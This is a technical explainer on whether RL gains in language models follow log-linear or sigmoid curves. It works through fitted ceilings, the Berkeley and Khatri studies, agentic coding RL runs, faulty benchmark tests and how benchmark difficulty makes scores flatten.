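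A frontier can also flatten. On the easy set, going beyond 512 attempts per problem didn't raise the frontier, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that it must eventually flatten when the model and the set of problems are fixed. The amount of training data affects where it flattens. With 6,000 training problems, 512 attempts per problem gave the best results at high compute budgets. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting.

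Even if the frontier is flat, a new recipe could still raise it, because the frontier covers only recipes that someone has tried. For coding, nobody has published enough comparable runs to draw a frontier. The fitted ceiling of 0.615 comes from a single run, which apparently used the standard batch size and answer length. In mathematics, a larger batch size and a longer answer length each gave a higher ceiling.

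## Can a straight line be told from an S-curve before it flattens?

A straight line and an S-curve usually can't be told apart before the S-curve flattens. With compute on a logarithmic axis, a sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint, so scores from that stretch fit a constant gain per doubling of compute about as well as they fit a curve with a ceiling. Log-linear gains like those Meta reported for Muse Spark could therefore be part of an S-curve that hasn't flattened yet.

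### An invented run

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 20% before RL, and its true curve is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a steepness B of 1. After C GPU-hours, its pass rate is

R(C) = 0.20 + 0.40 / (1 + 4,000/C)

A researcher tests the model five times between 1,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. The table compares the true curve with two alternatives the researcher might fit. One is a straight line through the scores at 1,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. The other is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 7,200 GPU-hours and a steepness of 0.79.

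| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 60% | Straight line | Sigmoid, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| 32,000 | 55.6% | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| 64,000 | 57.6% | 64.0% | 62.4% |

Up to 16,000 GPU-hours, both alternatives stay within 0.7 points of the true curve. If each score comes from 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.7 points is hard to detect in any one test. More tests during the run would help, because the line is too high at 2,000 GPU-hours and too low at 8,000. But two training runs with the same settings differ a little, which could hide a pattern this small.

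After two more doublings, the line is 6.4 points too high. The sigmoid with the 70% ceiling is 4.8 points too high, so knowing that the curve is a sigmoid doesn't tell the researcher where it will level off. The reason is in the formula for its slope, the gain per unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

slope = (A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the total gain made so far. At the midpoint, q is one half and the slope is (A − R₀) × B / 4. Scores near the midpoint therefore show the total gain multiplied by the steepness, but little about either one separately. In the example, that product is 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for the true curve and 0.50 × 0.79 ≈ 0.40 for the alternative.

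The researcher could have told a straight line from an S-curve much more easily with five scores between 4,000 and 64,000 GPU-hours. The gains per doubling would have been 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 points, and a line through the two end points would have missed the middle score by 3.2 points.

### The Berkeley test

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley compared a straight line and an S-curve on two real RL runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model. (The lead author is not the Cheng of the *IsoCompute Playbook*.) One run used 48,000 mathematics problems. The other added 5,000 coding problems, about one in eleven of the total. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each. A correct mathematics answer earned the full reward, while a program earned the fraction of its ten tests that it passed.

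They fitted a line and a sigmoid to the scores up to step 200, then trained both language models to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They tracked five benchmarks: three in mathematics, one in planning, and LiveCodeBench for coding. The sigmoid had to start at the base model's measured score, and its ceiling could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Within the fitted range, the line and the sigmoid were often nearly indistinguishable. The line fitted slightly better in three of the ten comparisons based on GPU-hours, even though it has two adjustable parameters and the sigmoid has three. This is possible because the line didn't have to start at the base model's score.

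After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line than to the sigmoid, but the mixed run levelled off. The sigmoid predicted the mixed run's average, mathematics and planning scores better, while the line overshot by more and more. The mixed run's later coding scores were harder to forecast, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to training noise.

With the same model and training method, a line fitted the mathematics run better and a sigmoid fitted the mixed run better. One run of each kind is too few to show that adding code makes RL level off sooner. The mixed run was also ahead when it flattened, with 46.2% on AIME 2024 at step 200, against 33.1% for the mathematics run.

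The fits were also worse for coding. With compute measured in GPU-hours, the sigmoid explained 87% to 88% of the variation in LiveCodeBench scores, and the line explained 85% to 86%. The study's headline figure of more than 99% seems to refer to the average score across the five benchmarks.

### A coding ceiling of 38%, 48.5% or 100%

The fitted ceilings for LiveCodeBench show how little these runs can tell us about the limit for coding.

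| Run | Measure of compute | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPU-hours | 1.000 | 0.39 | over 1 million |
| Mathematics | Steps | 1.000 | 0.53 | about 20,000 |
| Mathematics and code | GPU-hours | 0.485 | 0.59 | 8,930 |
| Mathematics and code | Steps | 0.380 | 1.44 | 57 |

The ceiling of 1.000 for the mathematics run is the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. It doesn't mean the model would eventually solve every problem. The fitted midpoint is more than a million GPU-hours, while the run had used roughly 4,000 by step 200. Cheng and colleagues call the midpoint weakly identified and warn that fitted ceilings in general do not establish long-run performance.

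For the mixed run, the fitted ceiling depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or steps. The model scored 29.4% before RL and 36.7% at step 200. The ceiling is 11.8 points above the step-200 score when fitted against GPU-hours and 1.3 points above it when fitted against steps.

Changing the unit should hardly affect the ceiling. According to the study, the logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of steps. If that relation were exact, C would equal k × sᵞ, where s is the number of steps and k and γ are constants, and so

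(C_mid/C)^B = (s_mid/s)^(γB)

A sigmoid in GPU-hours would then also be a sigmoid in steps, with a different steepness and midpoint but the same ceiling. This roughly holds for the other four benchmarks in the mixed run, where the ceilings differ by at most 2.2 points between the two units. For LiveCodeBench they differ by 10.5 points, so small departures from the exact relation moved the ceiling a long way.

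The fit based on steps explains 96% of the variation, compared with 87% for the fit based on GPU-hours, so the lower ceiling it implies has somewhat better support. The fit based on steps predicts that the model would make 90% of its total coding gain by about step 260. The fit based on GPU-hours predicts a larger gain, but reaching 90% of it would take about 370,000 GPU-hours, more than 80 times what the run had used by step 200.

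The extension to step 350 was too short to settle the matter. If the mixed run had used about 8,500 GPU-hours by then, the fitted values imply these LiveCodeBench scores:

| Forecast for step 350 | Score |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid in steps | 37.4% |
| Line in GPU-hours | 38.0% |
| Line in steps | 38.5% |
| Sigmoid in GPU-hours | 38.8% |

All four forecasts for step 350 fall within 1.5 points of one another, so we can't tell from a noisy score which is right. The sigmoid with the higher ceiling is above both lines, and the one with the lower ceiling is below both.

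Part of the difficulty is that the coding score rose so little. The mixed run gained 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench, and the mathematics run gained 5.9 without any coding problems, so this curve mostly measures how much mathematics training carries over to code. The extra coding data mattered more on CodeContests, where the mixed run gained 9.2 points and the mathematics run gained 2.6. A curve for CodeContests might have been more informative, but the study didn't fit one.

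### Why both shapes fit

Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the resemblance. They model RL by assuming that a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. One LiveCodeBench question, for example, asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before RL, the model used three strategies across 16 attempts, with binary search in 8 of them. After RL on mathematics, it used binary search in all 16.

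To make the mathematics manageable, they assume a single training problem, and they assume that after an early phase the model gets no better at carrying out its strategies. Everything then depends on u, the probability that the model chooses a valid strategy. Leaving out a small penalty term, the equation for its growth is

du/dC = k[u(1 − u)]²

where C is training time, which stands in for compute, and k is a constant. Growth is fastest when u is one half, at 0.0625k. It falls to 0.0081k, about an eighth of that, when u is 10% or 90%. The model learns slowly when it rarely picks a valid strategy because it has few successes to learn from, and slowly again near 100% because little is left to correct.

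The theorem covers a limited stretch of training in which u rises from a to b. Over that stretch, some sigmoid and some log-linear curve will each match the benchmark score with an error that shrinks at least as fast as (b − a)², so halving the stretch cuts the guaranteed maximum error to about a quarter. Both curves are local approximations of the same process. We should therefore expect either one to fit well over a short stretch, and a good fit there isn't evidence for one over the other.

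The paper is inconsistent about how large the errors can be. Its main text puts the upper limits below 1% when u rises by up to 30 percentage points. In an appendix example, u rises by 30 points, from 65% to 95%, but the limits are 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line. The actual errors could be smaller, but the example shows that the theoretical limit isn't always lower for the sigmoid, even late in training.

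In this model the score must eventually level off, because u is a probability and can't exceed 1. The equations also provide a possible reason for coding scores to level off gradually when most of the training is on mathematics. Once u is close to 1, the gap between the score on a benchmark problem and its limit shrinks in proportion to C^−c, where c measures how much that problem has in common with the training problem. A small c therefore acts like a small B. This would be consistent with the steepness of 0.39 for LiveCodeBench in the mathematics run, but the fits are so loose that the agreement may be a coincidence.

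The theorem can't show how close a real coding run is to its limit. Real training uses thousands of problems, and models presumably keep getting better at both choosing strategies and carrying them out.

### A power law against a sigmoid

The evidence for the sigmoid is stronger in mathematics. Khatri and colleagues compared it with a power law, the usual choice for pre-training curves, on their 100,000 GPU-hour run. The power law has the form

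R = A − D/C^B

where A is again the ceiling and D is a constant. They fitted both curves to the first half of the run, using two different starting points.

| Scores used in the fit, by GPU-hours | Power-law ceiling | Sigmoid ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late scores, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours.

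The two formulas are almost the same at high compute, so the difference must come from the early scores. Suppose the power law has the same ceiling and steepness as the fitted sigmoid, with D chosen so that the two agree late in the run. At four times the midpoint, the power law reaches 90% of the total gain and the sigmoid 91%. At the midpoint, the power law is still at the starting score, while the sigmoid has reached half the total gain. Earlier still, the power law falls below the starting score. Fitting the early scores even roughly therefore requires a smaller exponent, which makes the curve approach its limit more slowly and raises the estimated ceiling.

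This was a fair reason for Khatri and colleagues to prefer the sigmoid, but it doesn't show whether a straight line would fit as well, because both curves they tested have a ceiling and they report no log-linear fit. The two curves may also not have been fitted with equal freedom, since the search for the sigmoid's ceiling stopped at 0.80 and couldn't have returned 1.0. That limit probably made little difference, because the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside the search range.

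How far a run has gone when the forecast begins also matters. By that point, the 100,000 GPU-hour run had made about 93% of its fitted gain. Scout, the larger model, had made about 90%, as had the standard runs, in which the team used scores up to 8,000 GPU-hours to predict those up to 16,000. These forecasts show that a sigmoid can locate the ceiling once a run has started to flatten, but they don't show that it can do so from the straight part of the curve.

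### How firm is the published ceiling for code?

In Khatri and colleagues' joint training run on mathematics and code, the coding curve had made most of its fitted gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.615 depends much less on extrapolation than the Berkeley ceilings do.

The estimated ceiling for coding could still be off by a few points. The study's error margin of 0.02 comes from mathematics runs, and the coding curve is more gradual, which makes it harder to see where the score will end. As a rough check, if the coding score started at 30% and the fit covered 2,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.64, a steepness of 0.85 and a midpoint of about 1,840 GPU-hours would stay within 0.4 points of the published curve over that range, which is about the sampling error in a single score. A longer fit would narrow the range of plausible ceilings, and a second run with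 the same settings would show how much the ceiling varies by chance.

### What data would separate the shapes

Training further past the fitted range would help most in telling a straight line from an S-curve. In the invented run, the line and the true sigmoid are 2.4 points apart after one doubling of compute beyond that range and 6.4 points apart after two. The Berkeley runs and the largest run by Khatri and colleagues each went about one doubling past the fit. For a coding run still on the straight part of its curve, quadrupling the compute would be a much better test than doubling it, if the researchers publish their forecasts first and keep the recipe unchanged.

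Precise scores matter too, and a small benchmark can't provide them. AIME has 30 problems a year, and Cheng and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each, so the standard error from sampling is up to 1.6 points. A held-out set of 1,000 coding problems with 16 attempts at each would reduce that to 0.4. Beyond that, repeating the whole run two or three times would help more than adding attempts, which can't remove the differences between runs.

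The problems should also be moderately difficult for the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* left the easiest chess puzzles out of its main fits, because a strong model gains less from each tenfold increase in compute once it has nearly mastered the test. The paper also says that nobody can estimate a ceiling reliably until a run reaches its plateau, so it fitted lines to most of its runs.

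Researchers could also report every ceiling that fits almost as well as the best one, not just the best. For LiveCodeBench in the mixed Berkeley run, the range would have to span at least 38% to 48.5%. A simple check is to refit the curve as the run gets longer. If the estimated ceiling keeps rising with each new batch of scores, the run hasn't yet reached the part of the curve that determines the ceiling. Developers who log coding scores over thousands of RL steps could run this check on data they already have.

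## Does training on real software repositories follow the same curve?

The coding runs described so far mostly had a model write one program, which the training system then tested. Coding agents instead start from a bug report or feature request, look around an existing repository, edit files and run commands until they end the attempt. Published RL runs on these tasks raise scores, sometimes by a lot, but they are too short and their scores too noisy to distinguish a straight line from an S-curve. The runs do show that faulty tests or tight limits on each attempt can flatten a score, or make it fall, after very little compute.

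### One reward for a long attempt

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that works in a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything needed to run it. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, and the container returns the result. An attempt ends when the model submits its changes or reaches a limit of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens or 90 minutes. The system then runs tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, along with tests that check that the fix hasn't broken anything. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

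Some limits are much higher. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, allowed 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens. The reward for the whole attempt was still a single pass or fail.

Long attempts also mean fewer attempts for the same compute, and two studies give enough detail to calculate how many. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) trained a model on bugs that another AI agent had introduced by accident while adding features. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks built from real GitHub issues. The table compares both studies with the largest mathematics run by Khatri and colleagues.

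| Run | Parameters | Attempts | GPU-hours | Attempts per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, mathematics | 8 billion | 15.2 million | 100,000 | 152 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 billion | 10,240 | 168 to 401 | 26 to 61 |
| Sonwane and colleagues | 32 billion | 12,800 | 3,200 | 4 |

The 9-billion-parameter model made about 2.5 to 6 times fewer attempts per GPU-hour than the similarly sized model in the mathematics run. The 32-billion-parameter model made 38 times fewer. The three runs used different chips, so these ratios are rough. GPU-hours also exclude much of the computing used to run the projects and their tests, which Song and colleagues do on separate machines without GPUs.

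When each attempt takes this much compute, silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, waste more of it. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, a group of 4 attempts, as in SWE-Master, is silent 66% of the time, and a group of 8 is silent 43% of the time. A group of 32, as in CodeMidas, is silent only 3% of the time but takes eight times as many attempts as a group of 4. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, 38% of groups of 8 were silent, a little below Bay and Yearick's estimate of 44% for mathematics problems.

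Partial credit is one way around this. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) set the reward to the share of the new tests that pass, or to zero if the attempt breaks something that worked before. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new tests gets 0.25, so the update can favour the better of two failed attempts.

### The published runs

The next table lists scores before and after RL. It includes a run from *SWE-Universe*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, built 807,693 training tasks from GitHub.

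SWE-bench Pro has harder issues than SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers more programming languages. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. In SWE-Marathon, agents build complete systems, which can take hours. In ProgramBench, agents write whole programs, and the score used here is the share of tasks on which the agent passes at least 95% of the tests.

The name DeepSWE refers to two unrelated things. DeepSWE-Preview is a coding agent that Agentica and Together AI trained in 2025. The DeepSWE in the table is a benchmark of 113 feature requests that the company Datacurve released in 2026.

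| Study | Model before RL | RL training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | MiMo-V2.5 | Up to 70 steps of 1,024 attempts | CodeMidas validation | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| | | | DeepSWE | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| | | | ProgramBench | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| | | | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | 108 steps of 128 attempts | SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
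| | | | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| | | | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| | | | Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| | | | Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| | | | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, original tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 80 steps of 128 attempts, 168 to 401 GPU-hours | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| | | | SWE-bench Pro | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, audited tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | As above | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | 57.2% | 62.6% |
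| | | | SWE-bench Pro | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Sonwane and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 25 steps of 512 attempts, 3,200 GPU-hours | SWE-bench Verified | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 128 attempts per step | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 128 attempts per step | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Up to 200 turns per attempt | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% at its peak |

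The gains are not comparable across rows, partly because the models start RL at different stages. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by stronger models. This raised its score from below 10% to 57.8%, and RL then added 3.6 points.

The starting point makes a large difference to the gain from RL, even for a single model. Sonwane and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B at 25.0% on SWE-bench Verified without extra training, and they list DeepSWE-Preview, which applied RL directly to that model, at 42.2%. Their own run started RL from a fine-tuned version of the model at 49.9% and gained 2.5 points. DeepSWE-Preview gained far more from RL but ended 10 points lower, so comparing only the gains would be misleading.

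Fine-tuning also produced a gain similar to RL's 2.5 points, with less training compute. When Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on 1,200 successful attempts to fix their new bugs, it reached 51.9%, which is within sampling error of the RL result. Fine-tuning on a larger mixture reached 54.6%. By their count, a fine-tuning run took 80 GPU-hours and RL took 3,200, though this excludes the compute Claude Sonnet 4 used to produce the attempts. The comparison is more relevant to small open models than to frontier models, because a developer that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to produce attempts for it to train on.

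The large gains in the study by Mehta and colleagues also call for caution. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, and the 1,700 training tasks came from its own collections. They report one run on each benchmark, and several benchmarks are small. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, for example, means solving 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1. On SWE-bench Pro, the largest benchmark with 731 tasks, the gain was 4.7 points. Still, the results taken together are hard to attribute to luck, and they remain statistically significant on the benchmarks released after Surge AI had collected its training tasks.

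### A plateau at step 40?

We need intermediate scores to see whether returns were shrinking, and the CodeMidas run has a fairly detailed set. Ye and colleagues tested the model every five steps on 200 held-out tasks, with three attempts at each. The pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7% over 70 steps. From step 40 onwards it stayed roughly 8 to 10 points above the start, which looks like a plateau.

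This may not be a plateau. Going from step 40 to step 70 is only 0.8 of a doubling, so a log-linear curve that gained 2.5 points per doubling of steps would rise by 2 points and could stay within the same band. With 600 attempts per test, the standard error of a single score is also up to 2 points. The 44.7% came at step 70, the last step tested, so the score may still have been rising slowly when the run stopped.

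The curve is even harder to interpret without a compute axis. Ye and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, and the model's attempts grew longer during training, so later steps presumably used more compute than earlier ones.

They also repeated the run with smaller random samples of their 5,545 training tasks, which helps show what might be limiting the score. The last column below assumes that each step used 32 new tasks.

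| Training tasks available | Reported validation score | Step | Tasks used by that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.3% | 30 | 960 |
| 3,000 | 43.2% | 65 | 2,080 |
| 5,545 | 44.7% | 70 | 2,240 |

The run reached its reported score just as it would have finished its first pass through the 1,000 tasks, and it apparently did not improve in the next 40 steps. We would expect this if the model gained much more from new tasks than from repeated ones.

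Repeated tasks don't explain the gap between 3,000 and 5,545 tasks, because by step 70 a run would have used only 2,240, so neither run needed to repeat any. Two random samples of the same collection should teach a model about the same amount. The full set was ahead at every test from step 40 on, which counts against pure sampling error, but two training runs can differ by 1.5 points by chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that more high-quality tasks improve performance, but their evidence is stronger between 1,000 and 3,000 tasks than above 3,000.

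### A score that peaked and fell

The learning curve bends more clearly in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which also gives more evidence about the cause. They trained the same model for 80 steps on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, and separately on 512 tasks of similar difficulty whose tests they had audited. They repeated each run three times and checked progress every 10 steps on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

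Runs trained on the original and audited tasks had similar scores up to step 40. The average for the original tasks peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, when the average for the audited tasks was 53.0%. At that point, all three runs on audited tasks scored higher than all three on original tasks.

The recipe and the number of steps were the same, so neither can explain why one score fell and the other held up. The training tasks differed, mainly in whether their tests rewarded the right things. For the audit, two AI models from different companies compared each test with the text of the issue. Where they suspected a problem, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the researchers counted the test as faulty only if it rejected such a fix. The audit still relied on the models to judge whether the alternative was reasonable, though two of the researchers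 checked a sample. Of the 2,001 tasks checked this way, 55% had a test that could reject correct work.

One issue asked for a warning that a feature would soon be removed but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the project's fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the others failed only because their wording differed. The training update then made the matching sentence more likely and the other correct warnings less likely.

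Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves. In the original set, 74% of these tasks were faulty, with a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. But groups for never-solved tasks almost never have mixed rewards, so the faulty ones do little harm beyond wasting compute. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do affect training. They accounted for about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards, whether or not Zhang and colleagues had first removed the never-solved tasks.

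They can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing misleading rewards, because the audited set also contained hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, whereas the original set had many that it couldn't. Both explanations concern the tasks, but a developer who saw only the falling curve might have blamed RL itself.

The table of published runs does not show this fall because Zhang and colleagues used the checkpoint that scored best on the 100 issues. For the original tasks, that checkpoint came at step 20 or 30, so the 60.2% is the score of a model that had completed at most three eighths of its training. A line or sigmoid fitted to the rising scores would not have predicted the fall either.

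### When the limit on an attempt gets in the way

Song and colleagues found that, early in RL, their model sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests and never submitted its changes. About 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens and got no reward. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

The researchers tested the code from attempts that had reached a limit before submitting, and found that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the issue. They changed the system to submit the model's work when it reached a limit, and gave a correct fix half the usual reward in that case. After this change, the training reward rose from about 0.35 and then levelled off.

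In the first version of this run, a limit on the length of attempts and the rule for scoring attempts that reached it caused a problem that a developer could easily have taken as a sign that RL had stopped working on long tasks. Mathematics runs can have the same problem, as Khatri and colleagues found when more and more answers in their GRPO run were cut off.

The turn limit probably didn't keep the finished model from scoring above 61.4%. Song and colleagues tested it with limits from 25 to 150 turns, and its score rose strongly at first but began to level off beyond 125. They kept the context at 128,000 tokens throughout, so a larger context might still have helped.

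The cause of any plateau in the run by Chen and colleagues is unclear. They say that the score rose sharply to a "peak" of 42.0%, which suggests that it didn't keep rising to the end, but they don't say how much compute the gain took. A shortage of tasks seems unlikely, since the collection has over 800,000, but they removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model and don't say how many were left.

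Longer attempts can't explain all the gains either. After RL, the CodeMidas model used more turns on SWE-bench Pro (50, up from 37) but fewer on ProgramBench (123, down from 155). The model trained by Mehta and colleagues solved more DeepSWE tasks after RL, while its median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. RL similarly shortened answers in the work of Zavidnyi and colleagues.

### Training reward and benchmark scores

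Developers get the training reward at every step without running a separate test, while benchmarking a coding agent is slow and expensive. They may therefore be tempted to use the reward as the learning curve. Meta's strongest claim for Muse Spark was that scores on training tasks rose log-linearly.

On software tasks, training reward and benchmark scores can diverge quickly. In the main run by Sonwane and colleagues, the training reward passed 50% at step 25. Claude Sonnet 4 solves 41.4% of the same kind of bugs, so by this measure the small model had overtaken it. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66.9% and the trained model 52.4%. Some of the training reward may have come from seeing the same bugs more than once. The study reports statistics for 785 of these bugs, and 25 steps of 64 bugs each would go through a set of that size about twice.

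Sonwane and colleagues also describe a run with tighter limits of 32,000 tokens and 50 turns per attempt, in which the training reward rose while the SWE-bench Verified score fell. They believe their main run went better because it kept the limits used in the earlier fine-tuning stage, 64,000 tokens and 100 turns. A model that has learned to work within 100 turns has to change its approach to finish in 50, and the new approach may not suit a benchmark that allows 100.

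Zhang and colleagues show that training reward can't be used to rank sets of tasks by how much they help. The last column gives the average gain across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

| Training tasks | Average training reward | Gain on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, without those never solved | 60.6% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 57.8% | 3.9 points |
| Original tasks | 52.1% | 1.4 points |

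Taking out the never-solved tasks made the set easier, which raised the reward without making the model better at new tasks. (One weak run out of three pulled its gain down, so whether it was really worse than the original set is unclear.)

Tests can also be too lenient, which inflates the reward. On audited tasks, about a quarter of the fixes that passed were wrong because they broke something the tests didn't cover. When Zhang and colleagues added tests to catch some of these, the reward on the affected tasks dropped by about 13 points, but the model's benchmark scores did not change detectably.

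So neither a rising nor a flat training reward establishes whether more RL compute is making the model better at programming. Held-out tasks provide better evidence, although their tests can have the same faults.

### Why the shape might differ

Even with perfect tests and generous limits, training on repository tasks may follow a different curve. A software task often has many separate requirements, and the agent has to meet all of them, whereas a mathematics answer is right or wrong as a whole.

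Most of the failures that Mehta and colleagues examined were near misses. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, the median attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour. On one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything, but it defined two functions in the wrong place. The attempt counted as a failure because it passed only 121 of 137 tests.

Suppose that a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability, p. Its chance of completing the task is p²⁰:

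| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If training steadily raised the chance of meeting each requirement, the pass rate on tasks with many requirements would barely move at first and then climb quickly, so a gain of a few points per requirement would look like a large gain in ability. On simple tasks, the pass rate would rise earlier and more gently. Real requirements aren't independent, and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones, which would smooth the curve. Still, this difference is some reason not to assume that the steepness fitted to mathematics or single programs applies to repositories.

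It also means a pass rate near zero is weak evidence of whether training is working. The same model went from solving 1 of 74 tasks on Terminal-Bench 3 to solving 8 of the 66 that were scored, and from none to 5 of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4. Tracking the share of tests passed alongside the share of tasks completed would show earlier whether a run is making progress.

### Longer runs and missing numbers

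These runs are much smaller than the 100,000 GPU-hour mathematics run. BugPilot used about a thirtieth of that compute, and each run by Zhang and colleagues on the original or audited tasks used between a 250th and a 600th. CodeMidas made about 72,000 attempts in 70 steps, compared with 15 million attempts in the mathematics run. No run with a stated length exceeded 108 steps, whereas Khatri and colleagues excluded about the first 1,000 steps from most of their fits.

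Companies have gone much further, but they publish less about it. Cursor (Composer 1.5) and Microsoft (MAI-Thinking-1) both report coding scores that kept rising as RL continued, but neither says how much compute it used. Alibaba's result is even less informative because Chen and colleagues report only Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score after they applied their method, 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and not its score before.

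Nobody appears to have fitted a scaling law to the early part of an RL run on agentic software tasks, published the forecast, and then trained further to test it. None of the studies in the table fits a curve of score against RL compute.

Part of the reason is the amount of compute required. At the rates calculated above, matching the 15 million attempts of the mathematics run would take roughly 250,000 to 600,000 GPU-hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million with the 32-billion-parameter one. But a useful test could be much smaller. Extending one of the runs on audited tasks from 80 steps to 320 would take at most about 1,600 GPU-hours if each step took as many GPU-hours as before. It would need more than 512 tasks, since 320 steps would go through that set ten times. With enough audited tasks, the longer run would show whether the 53.0% at step 80 was near a ceiling.

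## When does a flat score reflect the benchmark rather than the training?

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so every curve on a fixed set of tasks eventually flattens, even if each doubling of RL compute still improves the model as much as the last. Where the curve flattens depends partly on how hard the tasks are and whether their tests are sound.

### Five groups of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has five equally large groups of tasks, from very easy to very hard, and the model learns each group over a fairly narrow range of compute. The pass rate on one group is

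r(C) = 1 / (1 + (m/C)²)

where C is RL compute and m is the compute at which the model passes half of that group's tasks. With this formula, the pass rate on a group climbs from 20% to 80% while compute quadruples. Let m be 1,000 GPU-hours for the easiest group and 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 for the others, which spaces the groups evenly along a logarithmic axis.

The benchmark score is the average of the five pass rates. At 16,000 GPU-hours, these are 99.6%, 94.1%, 50%, 5.9% and 0.4%, so the score is 50%. The table also gives the score on a longer benchmark with a sixth group, for which m is 1,024,000 GPU-hours.

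| Total GPU-hours | Score, five groups | Gain in points | Score, six groups | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | | 9.4% | |
| 4,000 | 30.1% | 19 | 25.1% | 16 |
| 16,000 | 50.0% | 20 | 41.7% | 17 |
| 64,000 | 69.9% | 20 | 58.3% | 17 |
| 256,000 | 88.7% | 19 | 74.9% | 17 |
| 1,024,000 | 98.7% | 10 | 90.6% | 16 |
| 4,096,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 99.0% | 8 |

Up to 256,000 GPU-hours, the five-group score rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling of compute, because the model starts on a harder group as it finishes an easier one. With n groups spaced d doublings apart, the score rises by about 100/(n × d) points per doubling. At a spacing of two doublings, that is 10 points for five groups and 8.3 for six.

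After 256,000 GPU-hours, the five-group benchmark has no harder problems left, and the next two quadruplings of compute add 10 points and then 1. On the six-group benchmark, they add 16 and 8. The model and its training are identical in both columns, but the curve bends at four times as much compute on the six-group benchmark.

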